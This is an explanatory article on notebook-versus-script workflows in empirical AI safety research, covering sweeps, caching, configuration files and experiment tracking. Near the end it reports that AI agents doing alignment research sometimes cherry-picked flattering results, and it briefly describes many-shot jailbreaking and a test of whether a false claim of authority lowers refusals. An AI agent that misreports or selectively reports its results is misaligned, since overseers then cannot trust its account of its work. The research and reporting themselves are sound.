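# Notebooks for exploration, scripts for large runs: coding workflow advice in empirical AI safety research

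## What is the advice, and who gives it?

Experienced researchers in empirical AI safety often advise newcomers to explore in notebooks and to move to scripts once an experiment grows large or they need to repeat it. Empirical AI safety research studies how AI systems behave, and why, by running experiments on them. When the system is a language model, an experiment is usually a Python program that gives the model inputs, collects its replies or internal activity, and computes a few numbers. Researchers mainly write these programs as notebooks or scripts. A notebook is a document made of code cells that the researcher runs one at a time, with each cell's output shown beneath it. Jupyter is the common format, and Colab is Google's hosted version. A script is a program file that runs from start to finish.

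Three of the people who give this advice also mentor new researchers. Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's weights and internal activity to learn how it works. Ethan Perez runs experiments on language models at Anthropic. John Hughes works with Perez and came into the field through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Hughes studies, among other things, how well models withstand deliberate attempts to make them misbehave.

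*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, a forum post by Hughes and Perez that Hughes mostly wrote, gives the fullest advice on when to use notebooks and when to use scripts. A sample folder name dated 9 January 2025 and a forum comment of 27 April 2025 that links to the post place it in early 2025, so its remarks on AI coding tools are nearly two years old. Nanda's advice for interpretability also starts with exploration, which *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) puts before understanding and writing up. He has told people new to machine-learning code to begin in a Colab notebook, though he later warned that Colab becomes constraining over the long term.

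All of this advice comes from practitioners. Hughes and Perez describe the tools and habits they use to get experiments done faster, and ask readers what works for them. Neither they nor Nanda ran a controlled comparison of researchers using notebooks and researchers using scripts.

### What the kernel keeps and a fresh process discards

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how often a model refuses requests, using a file of 200 requests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. Her program loads the model onto a GPU (the type of processor that language models normally run on), reads the requests, generates a reply to each, marks each reply as a refusal or not, and divides the number of refusals by 200. In her first version, the program marks a reply as a refusal if it contains the phrase "I can't help".

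In a notebook, each of these steps gets its own cell. A Python process called the kernel runs behind the notebook and keeps variables and loaded models in memory between cells. Once she has run the first three cells, the kernel holds the model, the requests and all 200 replies. She reads a dozen replies and notices that the model often declines with "I'm not able to", which her search misses. She edits the marking cell, then reruns it and the next one. The new refusal rate appears almost at once because the model and its replies are still in memory.

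Now suppose she has put the same steps in a script. Each run starts a new process with nothing loaded. When the process ends, the operating system frees its memory, including the model and the replies, and only what the script printed or saved to disk survives. To correct the search phrase, she has to edit the file and run it again, which reloads the model and regenerates the 200 replies, even though nothing was wrong with them. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of using AI agents for research, describes a typical case in which an agent's script runs for several minutes, hits a trivial error just after loading the models, and has to repeat the whole setup.

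She can narrow the gap by giving each slow step its own script, as a commenter on Hughes and Perez's post suggests, so that she can inspect one step's output before starting the next. If the first script saves the model's replies to a file, a second could redo the marking without querying the model again. That takes some planning, though, and on the first afternoon she may not know which steps she will want to redo.

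A drawback of the kernel's memory is that it reflects every cell she has run, in the order she ran them, so it may no longer match the code on her screen. A fresh process starts without values left over from earlier attempts.

### Runs, sweeps, seeds and configuration files

Each time she measures the refusal rate, she uses a particular model, file of requests, instruction placed before each request, maximum reply length and temperature, whether she chose them or left them at their defaults. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. A run is one execution of the experiment with one fixed group of settings.

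At any temperature above zero, the program draws each word or piece of a word at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. Two runs with identical settings can therefore give different results, say 58 refusals and then 65. A random seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices so she can repeat them. If she keeps the seed, software and hardware the same, she should get the same replies, or very nearly. If she changes only the seed, she learns how much the refusal rate varies by chance.

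If the 200 requests have on average a 30% chance of drawing a refusal, and the replies are independent of each other, the number of refusals varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of at most √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5, which is roughly 3 percentage points. If one wording of the instruction gives 30% refusals and another gives 28%, she can learn almost nothing about the effect of the wording from a single run of each.

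The researcher runs a sweep, a group of runs that differ only in chosen settings. Three temperatures with five seeds each make 15 runs, and repeating those on four models makes 60. In a notebook she would probably change the settings by hand in a cell near the top, which is fine for three runs but a poor idea for 60. A configuration file lists a run's settings separately from the code. The script reads the file when it starts, and the file remains as a record of what she ran. Command-line arguments, which Hughes and Perez recommend for all Python scripts in larger projects, serve much the same purpose. The researcher types the settings after the script's name or saves the whole command in a small wrapper script.

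### The file format and the way of working

"Notebook" can mean a file format or an interactive way of working. The file format, .ipynb, stores code, text and saved outputs, including images, in a structured form that people don't normally read directly. In the interactive way of working, the researcher sends pieces of code to a live kernel and looks at each result before deciding what to do next.

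A plain Python file can give her the second without the first. She divides it with lines that begin with `#%%`:

```python
#%% load the model and the requests
model = load_model("small-chat-model")
requests = read_requests("requests.txt")

#%% generate a reply to each request
replies = [model.reply(r) for r in requests]

#%% work out the refusal rate
rate = sum(is_refusal(x) for x in replies) / len(replies)
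print(rate)
```

Python ignores any line that starts with `#`, so this file runs from top to bottom as an ordinary script. An editor such as VS Code treats each marker as the start of a cell, sends that cell to a kernel when she runs it, and shows the output in a panel beside the code. The commenter who suggested separate scripts for slow steps also recommends this format, saying it works well with AI code completion, editors and Git, the program most researchers use to track versions of their code.

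Some complaints about notebooks concern the file, and others concern the kernel. Saved outputs, for example, enlarge the file's version history. Hughes and Perez recommend nbstripout, which removes the outputs automatically, and ReviewNB, which makes .ipynb files easier to review. A researcher who moves to `#%%` files avoids these problems, but she can still have stale values in memory because she is still using a kernel. If she keeps the .ipynb file, she can get the same clean start as a script by restarting the kernel and running every cell in order.

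Goodfire ran into the same distinction between the notebook format and a live session when using AI agents. Some agents could edit notebook files but left the researcher to run the cells and report the results. Goodfire built a tool that connects the agent to the kernel.

### De-risk mode and extended project mode

Hughes and Perez say the choice between notebooks and scripts depends on the state of the project. They distinguish de-risk mode, which is quick work to test whether an idea is worth pursuing, from extended project mode, which is longer work with structured code, review and repeatable runs.

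| | De-risk mode | Extended project mode |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer the most important questions fast, with little overhead | Keep the code sound and usable by several people over a longer period |
| Form of the code | Mostly notebooks, which researchers may freely copy and alter | Scripts and shared modules, with notebooks for analysis |
| Code standards | Little documentation, no strict style, no general-purpose pipeline | Tests, version control and automatic quality checks |
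| Review | Frequent talk about goals and next steps in place of thorough code review | Colleagues review the core code before it joins the shared codebase |
| When to use it | At the start, while nobody knows if the idea works | Once the idea has held up and needs more computing power or more people |

In the refusal experiment, the researcher might first test whether a false claim of authority ("I am a police officer") makes the model refuse less. One model, 200 requests and a notebook are enough for a first look. If the refusal rate goes from 30% to 29%, she will probably drop the idea. If it falls to 5%, she may want to work with two colleagues to test it on a dozen models with thousands of requests. Hughes and Perez would advise her to rewrite the code at that point, mainly because a single bug in a large project can mean redoing days or weeks of runs. They add that notebooks are notorious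 for bugs, and that rewriting the code often reveals some.

The order is a default. Some projects start in extended project mode because they need a lot of infrastructure before anything will run, the collaborators prefer to work that way, or someone has already shown that the idea works.

Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode, though the post gives no time records to support that figure. For example, his group used a notebook of about 50 lines to first test many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Hughes and Perez report that Anthropic's Alignment Science team also does most of its initial experiments in de-risk mode and switches modes only sometimes, for larger and more sustained efforts.

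Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar distinction in its engineering guide between "individual sprint mode" and "standard mode". Those labels suggest a short burst followed by a return to normal. Hughes and Perez chose other names because much of their own research can stay in the early mode for a long time, and for Perez that mode is the normal one.

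### Notebooks and scripts in the same project

Like Nanda, Hughes and Perez recommend notebooks, both for trying out an idea at the start of a project and for analysing the results at the end. They advise researchers to keep a dated folder for each experiment and to number the files in the order they ran them. In their example, the first file is a script that runs a standard set of harmful requests, the second is a script that classifies the replies, and the third is a notebook that analyses how often the attack succeeded. The scripts handle the slow, repetitive work, and the notebook is for exploring the results, because researchers seldom know in advance which plots they will want.

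Even in extended project mode, when a proposed change consists only of notebooks and experiment scripts, they often approve and merge it themselves without waiting for a colleague. They save careful review for the core code that other experiments depend on.

A researcher can also mix exploration and long runs within a single day. The commenter who favours `#%%` files advises always having at least one slow experiment script running in the background and a second file open for exploring data and plotting. Our researcher could leave her 60 runs going while she reads the replies from the first few.

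Nanda shared the post with the people he mentors and commented that much of it, but not all, applies to interpretability. He said the time between experiments there is often much shorter, a few minutes or even seconds, and almost an entire project often stays in the de-risking stage. Hughes did not dispute this in his reply, and asked whether Nanda or his students had other tools to recommend.

Nanda's remark fits Hughes and Perez's rule, which is to switch from notebooks to scripts when runs become expensive and several people depend on the code. An interpretability researcher who works alone on a small model, with experiments that finish in seconds, can find a bug, fix it and rerun the experiment faster than a colleague could review the code. She may finish the project without ever having a reason to switch.

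## Why explore in a notebook?

Nanda likes notebooks because of how he thinks about research projects, which he divides into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, she tries things out to learn what is going on and which questions are worth asking. In understanding, she looks for evidence for and against a specific hypothesis. In distillation, she reduces her findings to a few claims, strengthens the evidence for them until it would persuade a sceptic, and writes them up. She may return to exploration if she gets a strange result at a later stage.

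An exploration might start from a loose question, such as what changes inside a language model when it is trained to chat. It could lead to the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis to test while they are still exploring. He tells newcomers that working out what is happening and what to plan will often take more than half of a project.

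### Information per unit of time

While exploring, researchers should try to gain as much information as they can per unit of time. Nanda explains why in the post *My Research Process* (April 2025). Researchers usually start out confused and have to run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next. Each experiment depends on the last result, so they can't run all the experiments at once, and the time from idea to result limits how fast they learn. They often can't tell in advance which experiment will be the most useful, but they can estimate how long each will take, so Nanda suggests often running the fast ones first.

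An earlier source for this way of ranking experiments is Steinhardt's (2018) *Research as a stochastic decision process*, which argued that researchers on uncertain projects should rank tasks by how informative they are per unit of time, and that doing the quickest task first often backfires. Suppose a 5-minute test has a 5% chance of showing that an idea is hopeless, and a 20-minute test has a 60% chance. The short test offers 1 percentage point per minute and the long one offers 3, so the long one should come first. Nanda's preference for fast experiments makes sense when a researcher can't guess those chances. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez repeats Steinhardt's advice to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate".

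By September 2025 Nanda had turned the principle into rules for newcomers. If experiments are quick to run, they should make a new plot at least every few minutes. If they have learned nothing in two hours, they should change their approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. Before any experiment longer than 30 minutes, they should ask whether something else would teach them more in that time. He wrote these limits for practice projects of one to five days. For full projects, he suggests changing approach after five hours without learning anything and seriously considering a new direction after two days.

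Nanda writes that "Coding in a notebook is a lifesaver" for keeping this cycle short, and names Jupyter, VS Code's interactive mode and Colab as options. His other tips also help keep it short. He suggests that the researcher test her code on a small model before using the one she cares about, and keep her results in a table she can plot however she likes instead of relying on a dashboard with fixed charts.

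He says flexible tools matter most early in a project and fast, robust ones may matter more later, but he doesn't give a rule for when to leave notebooks. His example is a library that a researcher might write during distillation for one kind of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) because she needs to do it many times. He also warns that people who hurry can lose more time to the bugs they introduce than they save.

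### How loading time adds up

Suppose the researcher's model takes 3 minutes to load and each test takes 10 seconds. If she restarts a script for every test, 20 tests take 20 × (180 + 10) seconds, or about 63 minutes. If she keeps one notebook kernel running, she loads the model once, and the same tests take 180 + 20 × 10 seconds, or just over 6 minutes.

In general, if loading takes *L* and each test takes *t*, then *n* tests take *n*(*L* + *t*) with a restarted script and *L* + *nt* in a kernel. The kernel saves (*n* − 1)*L*, which is every load after the first. How much that matters depends on how *L* compares with *t*:

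| Loading time | Time per test | 20 tests, restarting a script | 20 tests in one kernel | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 10 seconds | 63 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 1.5 |
| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 11 hours | 10 hours | 1.1 |

With a small model that loads in 5 seconds, she saves about a minute and a half. If each test takes half an hour, she still saves 57 minutes, but she would hardly notice that over 11 hours, and she would probably be doing something else while the tests ran. Perez's experiments are often even longer. He advises researchers to keep the ones they run frequently under about 16 hours, so that they can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and write the next one during the day. A 3-minute load doesn't matter on that schedule.

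The tenfold figure also leaves out the time she spends thinking. If she looks at each result for two minutes before starting the next test, she can run 54 tests in two hours with a kernel and 23 with a script. She learns a little over twice as fast with the kernel, which is still a large gain if she gives up on an approach at Nanda's two-hour limit.

Restarting the kernel or switching models also reduces the saving. She has to load the model again after each restart, and she has to load a new model whether she works in a notebook or a script. If she sends requests over the internet to a model on a company's servers, she has no model to load. The kernel still holds the replies she has paid for, but she could also keep those in a file on disk.

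### The Othello-GPT project

Nanda has published a detailed account of exploring Othello-GPT, a small model built like a language model and trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input is only the list of moves so far. The researchers who built it had recovered the state of the board from its internal activity using probes, which are small models trained to read one kind of information from a larger model. They needed non-linear probes because linear ones, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, had done badly.

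Nanda wanted to see how fast he could do research, and got his core results in about 20 hours over two and a half days. He wrote the code in a .py file and ran it piece by piece in VS Code's interactive mode, so he had a live kernel without a notebook file.

He began by playing Othello for at least half an hour, putting the games into a convenient format, and writing functions to plot the board. He kept all 4.5 million games in memory, though he later thought 10,000 would have been more than enough. He also stored the model's internal activity on 100 games so he could look at it without rerunning the model. A script would have to load things like these again each time it ran.

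His first plots showed which of the model's layers contributed most to its choice of move. Then he plotted how much the model drew on each earlier move and got stuck, because he couldn't make much sense of the result.

Next he tried activation patching, which means running a model on two nearly identical inputs, copying part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and seeing how much the output changes. Nanda took the first 30 moves of one game and made a second version that differed only in the last move. The change made one square, C0 in his labelling, illegal for the next player. He plotted the effect of copying each layer, then individual neurons, and found that a few neurons mattered a great deal. Copying one of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, restored about 75% of the model's original score for C0.

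He stopped what he was doing to find out what this neuron responded to. From about 3,000 moves in 50 games, he took the 30 on which it was most active and compared the boards. Some had a black piece on D1 and a white piece on E2, and others had the reverse. When he swapped the colours on every other move, so that the plot showed the current player's pieces against the opponent's, the examples agreed. The neuron was active when the opponent had a piece on D1 and the current player had one on E2. C0, D1 and E2 lie on one diagonal, so a player who moves to C0 in that position traps the opponent's piece, which makes the move legal.

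Nanda guessed that the model records pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. That would explain why earlier linear probes had failed, since they were trained to predict fixed colours across both players' turns. His instinct was to check more neurons first, but he instead trained linear probes on the even-numbered and odd-numbered moves separately, and they worked on the first long training run.

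Almost every step depended on the plot before it. He couldn't have planned to average the boards for neuron 1393 before he knew the neuron mattered, and he only thought of swapping the colours after looking at the examples. A researcher writing the whole analysis in advance would have had to guess these steps.

It is hard to say how much the live kernel contributed. Nanda thought the most important change was suppressing his perfectionism and acting on rough guesses. He also called good, responsive tools crucial, but he was using a library he had written and had years of relevant experience. He spent about four hours on polished plots and thought he could have managed with far less. He warned readers against generalising from one example, said he had probably been lucky, and wasn't sure that newcomers should try to work this fast.

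### Perez's 50 lines of code

Perez mostly studies how models respond to prompts, so he often has no model to load. He still explores in notebooks, as he did with the 50-line test of many-shot jailbreaking. That test shows how little code a researcher may need to find out whether an idea deserves a larger project. Hughes and Perez don't report how long the test took, so we can't tell from it whether a script would have been slower.

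Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* recommends trying an idea before writing any code, where possible, by sending 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window. Perez notes that a single message can sometimes settle a question. After that, the researcher adds a few worked examples to the prompt, then many more, then generates several replies and keeps the best, and only later tries fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, is generally the last resort because it needs more computing power and more complicated code.

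A short notebook is a middle step between trying prompts in a chat window and building a proper codebase. With 50 lines of code, a researcher can run the same test on a few hundred prompts and count the results, and she loses little if she throws the code away. Perez wants his collaborators to strongly favour speed over code quality until poor code noticeably slows the project down.

### Nanda's changing advice on Colab

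Nanda wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for people at a weekend hackathon. He recommended copying a demonstration into a Colab notebook and told them "do not get involved in tech setup!" Colab offered free GPUs and came with the main software installed. Spending an afternoon configuring a rented machine would have used up a good part of the weekend's research time.

He gave similar advice to beginners with more time, but also described Colab's limits. A free Colab notebook could handle models up to about the size of GPT-2 Medium, which has a little over 300 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). He thought beginners would probably want a dedicated virtual machine, a computer rented over the internet, for code that ran longer than an hour.

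In September 2025 he still suggested Colab for getting started fast, but called it very constraining in the long term and told newcomers to learn to rent and use a cloud GPU. By then he was recommending much larger models for them to study. His complaint is about running code on Colab, not about notebooks. A researcher can run Jupyter or VS Code's interactive mode on a rented machine and work the same way.

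### Do coding agents benefit too?

A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps, also has to wait for a model to load. Goodfire used agents for interpretability research for several months in 2025 and said the biggest lesson was to give them direct access to a live notebook. With a running kernel, the agent doesn't have to repeat its setup after every small error. Goodfire points out that long setup code uses tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as well as time.

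Goodfire also found that agents working with scripts tended to make a new copy of a file for each change instead of editing the original. Projects filled up with files like `run_analysis_new.py` and `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`, along with scattered images. In a notebook, the code for an experiment sits beside its plots and the agent's notes, and Goodfire's agent gives each notebook a timestamp and a descriptive name. This makes it easier for people to review the work, which Goodfire considers the main bottleneck in scaling up experiments by agents.

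The notebook tool also lets a researcher discuss a result with the agent, have it run a few cells, and discuss the output. Goodfire's account is based on practical experience and includes no controlled comparison of agents with and without notebooks. Goodfire released a set of interpretability tasks that agents can attempt in notebooks, but says they aren't formal benchmarks.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) compares agents with and without a kernel that keeps its variables between steps. In its system, ExperiGen, one AI agent proposes hypotheses about a dataset and another tests them by writing Python. On a task of telling deceptive hotel reviews from truthful ones, the system made 91 errors when the kernel kept its variables and 1,213 when it started empty at each step. Without the saved variables, the agent also had to process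 3.9 times as much text.

That is a large difference, and it fits Goodfire's explanation. But it comes from one data-analysis task, and the comparison agent lost everything between steps. Some of its extra errors may have come from code that referred to a variable from the previous step. An agent that writes complete scripts and saves its intermediate results to disk would probably make fewer such errors.

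*DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents do data-science work on a real computer, is weaker evidence that the kernel helps. Agents did consistently better on tasks in Jupyter than on tasks in VS Code, mainly because they had fewer failures with the terminal and the software environment. So Jupyter may have helped by giving them less to set up, whether or not they used its memory. Saving steps wouldn't have helped them much either, since raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 only increased the success rate from 24.5% to 25.8%.

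Some researchers now explore without a live notebook. *Tips on Leveraging AI for Empirical Research*, a 2026 post by a researcher whose work is mostly exploratory, describes giving an agent the context for an experiment, letting it run everything on a cloud GPU, and coming back later to read a report. The experiments are scripts that save their intermediate results, so a failed run can resume without repeating finished work. The researcher often has several agents running at once. A few minutes of loading matter much less when nobody is waiting, and the researcher now spends more time reviewing the agents' work than on anything else.

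## How do scripts make large runs repeatable?

Suppose false claims of authority did cut the refusal rate from 30% to 5%, and the researcher now wants to train this weakness out of the model. She plans to fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests from people claiming to be police officers. She has two datasets, one with only refusals and one that also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model that learns only from refusals may start refusing everything.

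She also has to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. A rate that is too low hardly changes the model, and one that is too high can ruin it. The longest comment on Hughes and Perez's post lists trying only one learning rate as a mistake to avoid. If the usual value is about 1e-4 (0.0001), the commenter would start with 1e-5, 3e-5, 1e-4 and 3e-4. Testing four learning rates with three seeds on each of two datasets takes 24 runs. At 40 minutes each, they take 16 hours on one GPU or 4 hours on four.

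### One command for each run

The researcher lists the sweep's settings in a configuration file, `sweep.json`:

```json
{
  "datasets": ["refusals", "mixed"],
  "learning_rates": [1e-5, 3e-5, 1e-4, 3e-4],
  "seeds": [0, 1, 2]
}
```

Her training script, `train.py`, handles a single run. It declares its settings in a data class, a Python structure that gives each setting a name, a type and sometimes a default value:

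```python
@dataclass
class Args:
    dataset: str
    learning_rate: float
    seed: int
    model: str = "small-chat-model"
    n_train: int = 2000
    n_test: int = 200
```

Hughes and Perez use a package called simple_parsing, which fills in a data class like this from the command line. She can then launch one run with one command:

```bash
python train.py --dataset mixed --learning_rate 1e-4 --seed 0
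```

This catches misspelled setting names, which are easy to miss in a notebook. If she types `learning_rte = 3e-4` in a cell, Python creates a new variable and the model trains at the old rate, with no error message. If she misspells the setting on the command line, the script stops before training starts. The script also saves the whole data class to a file, including the defaults she didn't type. If a colleague later raises the default for `n_train` to 5,000, her file still shows the 2,000 that her run used.

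Before starting the sweep, she does a trial run with `n_train` set to 20. The commenter advises getting a script as quickly as possible to the places where it could crash. Otherwise, a mistake in the code that saves the model would only show up after 40 minutes, on all four GPUs.

A few lines of Python then write the queue, with `cfg` holding the contents of `sweep.json`:

```python
for d in cfg["datasets"]:
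    for lr in cfg["learning_rates"]:
        for s in cfg["seeds"]:
            print(f"python train.py --dataset {d} --learning_rate {lr} --seed {s}")
```

The loop prints 24 commands, so she can't accidentally skip or repeat a combination. She passes them to simple-gpu-scheduler, one of the tools Hughes and Perez suggest, which runs a command on each free GPU and starts the next when a GPU becomes free. She uses the scheduler inside tmux, which keeps jobs running on a remote machine after she closes her laptop.

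### What goes in the experiment folder

By the end, her folder looks like this, with one of the 24 run folders shown:

```
experiments/authority/261205_learning_rate_sweep/
    sweep.json
    1_make_queue.py
    2_train.sh
    3_classify.sh
    4_analyse.ipynb
    runs/
        mixed_lr0.0001_seed0/
            args.json
            commit.txt
            log.txt
            model/
            replies.jsonl
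```

The folder name starts with the year, month and day, so sorting folders alphabetically also sorts them by date. A colleague can tell from the numbers which step comes first.

To run a second sweep on a different model, she copies the small files into a new folder and changes a line or two. Programmers usually try to avoid duplicating code, but Hughes and Perez accept it here, even when only a few settings or file paths differ. If both sweeps shared one launch script, editing it for the second would overwrite the record of the first. With separate copies, she can repeat the first sweep months later if a paper's reviewers ask for another test.

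Thomas Hegghammer (2026), in *Organising data-rich projects*, gives nearly the opposite advice, to keep every script unique and regularly delete what is no longer needed. He wrote it after almost losing track of two of his project folders, and says coding agents made the problem worse by making code so easy to produce. He is describing a pipeline that turns raw data into results, where two versions of a step cause confusion about which one counts. A launch script in a dated folder is closer to a lab record. His advice would apply if she copied the function that marks refusals into ten folders, because she would have to fix any bug ten times. Hughes and Perez avoid this in larger projects by moving core functions into shared code.

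But shared code changes too, so each run also saves its commit hash, the identifier Git gives to an exact version of the code. If she fixes a bug halfway through the sweep, `commit.txt` shows which runs came before the fix. The hash doesn't cover edits she hasn't committed. Hughes and Perez suggest researchers might even save a copy of the entire codebase.

That precaution matters more if she follows another of their tips and turns on autosave in her editor. Each run in the queue starts a new process that reads the current code, so if she edits `train.py` during the ninth run, a later run could start with her edit half finished. She can avoid this by running the queue from a separate copy of the code.

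After training, each run sends the model 200 test requests and writes the replies to a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line. Each record contains the request, the reply and the run's settings. If the program crashes while writing, the finished lines remain readable, whereas a single JSON list would be invalid without its closing bracket.

### Caching and resuming

The sweep produces 24 × 200 = 4,800 replies. Searching for phrases like "I can't help" missed some refusals earlier, so the researcher now asks a larger model to classify each reply. She reaches it through an API, an interface that lets her program send requests to a company's servers. At 2 seconds per request, sending them one after another takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. Sending 50 at a time takes just over 3 minutes, but the company may reject requests that arrive too fast.

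Suppose that happens and her program stops after 2,920 replies. Without a cache, she has to buy those classifications again. With one, she can lower the number of simultaneous requests, restart, and pay only for the remaining 1,880. Hughes and Perez recommend caching partly for this reason. The commenter says a cache takes only a few lines of code if each response gets its own file:

```python
def ask(request, sample=0):
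    text = json.dumps([request, sample], sort_keys=True)
    key = hashlib.md5(text.encode()).hexdigest()
    file = CACHE / f"{key}.json"
    if not file.exists():
        file.write_text(json.dumps(call_api(request)))
    return json.loads(file.read_text())
```

The function turns the request into a short key using md5, which always gives the same key for the same text. If a file named after that key exists, the function returns the stored response. Otherwise it calls the API and saves the result.

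The cache helps only if the restarted program sends exactly the same requests. Say her classification prompt includes five worked examples, which the program draws at random from a pool of 20 each time it starts. There are 1,860,480 possible ordered draws, so unless she has set a seed, the program will almost certainly make a different one after the restart. Every prompt will then change, and none of the 2,920 stored responses will match. The cache also makes the experiment more repeatable, because it returns the same responses each time, while the API might classify a few replies differently the second time.

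She could cause the same failure by using Python's built-in `hash` function instead of md5. By default, Python mixes a new random value into string hashes each time a process starts, so the same prompt gets a different key in the next process. In a notebook, she might not notice the mistake for days, because the kernel is one long process and the cache works until she restarts it or moves the code into a script.

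A cache key that leaves out a setting causes a worse problem, because the program returns the wrong response without an error. Agno's *Response Caching*, a documentation page for an AI agent framework, warns users to keep the model's settings fixed because the key doesn't include temperature. A researcher who compared three temperatures using that cache would get the first temperature's replies all three times and might conclude that temperature has no effect. AgentOpt's *Response Caching* describes a safer design for a tool that helps choose between models, with a key that covers the model, the messages and the other parameters.

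Even with a complete key, a cache can give a researcher the wrong results when she wants several different answers to the same question. CoreWeave, a cloud company, offers a cache that returns the stored response even when the temperature is above zero. Daniel Tan, an alignment researcher, has studied models that give harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. One of these models did so about 5% of the time, and Tan recommended about 100 samples per question to reproduce the result. With a simple cache, the researcher could collect 100 copies of the first answer, and each question would score either 0% or 100%. The `sample` number in the function above prevents this by giving each repeat its own key.

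Training runs also need a way to resume. The simplest is to have `train.py` write a small file when each run finishes, and exit at once if that run's file already exists. Checking only for the run's folder would skip crashed runs, since they leave a folder too. To resume a run from the middle, she would have to save the model's weights, the state of the training algorithm, its position in the data and the state of the random number generator. That is worth doing for a two-day run, but she can just restart a 40-minute one.

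### Analysing and tracking the runs

She does the analysis in a notebook. Pandas, a Python library for working with tables, can read all the results in a few lines. Here `refused` is the label that the classification step added to each record:

```python
files = Path("runs").glob("*/replies.jsonl")
df = pd.concat(pd.read_json(f, lines=True) for f in files)

by_run = df.groupby(["dataset", "learning_rate", "seed"])["refused"].mean()
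by_run.groupby(level=["dataset", "learning_rate"]).agg(["count", "mean", "std"])
```

The last line produces a table with eight rows, one for each combination of dataset and learning rate. `count` should be 3 in every row, and a 2 means a run is missing. `std` shows how much the refusal rate varied between seeds.

These files are enough for the analysis, but reading 24 logs is a poor way to watch a sweep in progress. Weights & Biases is an online service that collects numbers from each run and plots them during training. If the error rises sharply in the runs at 3e-4, she can see it within minutes and stop them. Hughes and Perez find the service very useful for experiments in general and for following fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's servers.

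Many of their projects also keep a shared table in Notion, a note-taking app, with one row per experiment. The columns list the experiment's name, tags, the people involved, when someone last updated it, and whether it is finished. Each row opens a page where the team quickly adds figures and thoughts, which can be messy. She would write there why she ran the sweep and what she made of the results, since both are hard to reconstruct from settings and scores.

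The commenter is less keen on tracking services and would drop Weights & Biases as soon as it became mildly annoying, storing JSON or JSONL files locally instead. The commenter also advises using as few libraries you don't understand as possible. This seems reasonable for someone working alone on 40-minute runs. A live tracking page helps more when several people share the results or when a failed run wastes days.

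A project can also combine these methods. Marin, an open project for developing language models, keeps one Python file for each experiment and puts the number of the experiment's GitHub discussion in the file name. The software writes a JSON record for each run, and the experiment's web page links to Weights & Biases for the training steps.

Whichever method she picks, she should record enough to answer questions about the classifications. *Reproducibility and cost*, a guide to the R package LLMR, lists what others will ask about a study that uses a language model to produce data: the model, its settings, the date, the prompt, the stability of the labels and the cost. A log of training error contains none of this information. To check stability, she could classify a few hundred replies twice, with the cache off, and count how many labels change.

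She doesn't have to build all of this herself. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, runs tests on language models and scores the answers. By early 2025, it handled caching and simultaneous requests and had a viewer for reading every input and output. Hughes and Perez released their own code, safety-tooling, around then. It includes a common way to call different models' APIs and tools for fine-tuning, and a researcher can add it to a project without adopting its coding standards. They acknowledged that Inspect already did much of the same and more, and planned to add features that Inspect lacked.

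### Leaving an agent to run the sweep

Tan also wrote *Tips on Leveraging AI for Empirical Research*, the July 2026 post about letting agents run whole experiments on a cloud GPU. In it, Tan lists five properties that experiment code should have and reports being much more confident in handing work to agents because of them. The examples of failure below apply these properties to the 24-run sweep.

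| Property | What Tan asks for | What could go wrong overnight without it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same script with the same arguments gives exactly the same output | A surprising result changes on a rerun, and nobody can tell whether the agent's latest edit or chance caused it |
| Resumability | Restarting a failed run is effortless and repeats no finished work | A crash at 2 a.m. wastes the runs that had already finished |
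| Visibility | Anyone can easily see what is running, what failed and why | Five runs fail, and the agent's report averages the other 19 |
| Persistence | Trained models and results are easy to save and reuse | The rented machine shuts down with the only copy of the models |
| Lineage | For any saved file, it is easy to find out how the program made it | The agent tried three classification prompts, and nobody knows which one is behind the plot |

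A researcher who runs the sweep herself can fill some gaps in the record from memory. She knows, for example, that she restarted the fifth run and changed the prompt after lunch. If an agent ran it, she has only its report, its transcript and the files it saved.

Tan says satisfying all five isn't trivial, and wrote a program called stagehand to enforce them. The researcher lists an experiment's steps and how they depend on each other, and stagehand runs them and shows their progress on a live dashboard. Another of Tan's tools copies the code to a temporary rented machine, runs it and brings the results back. Tan also gives each agent its own copy of the code so that agents working at the same time don't interfere with each other.

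Good records also make it harder for an agent to pick a flattering result. Anthropic already knew that its Claude models could cherry-pick results when it had a model check about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing alignment research. The check found attempts to cheat in 39 transcripts (2.4%). When refusal rates vary by chance by about 3 percentage points between runs, an agent that runs the same settings ten times and reports only the highest rate will overstate the true rate by about 4.6 points on average. The report would look normal, but the folder would contain all ten runs if the agent couldn't delete any.

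### Limits of exact repetition

Some variation is outside the researcher's control. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most probable next word, but Hughes and Perez warn that APIs can still give different replies to the same prompt. One cause is that a server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which slightly changes the totals because of rounding. If two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

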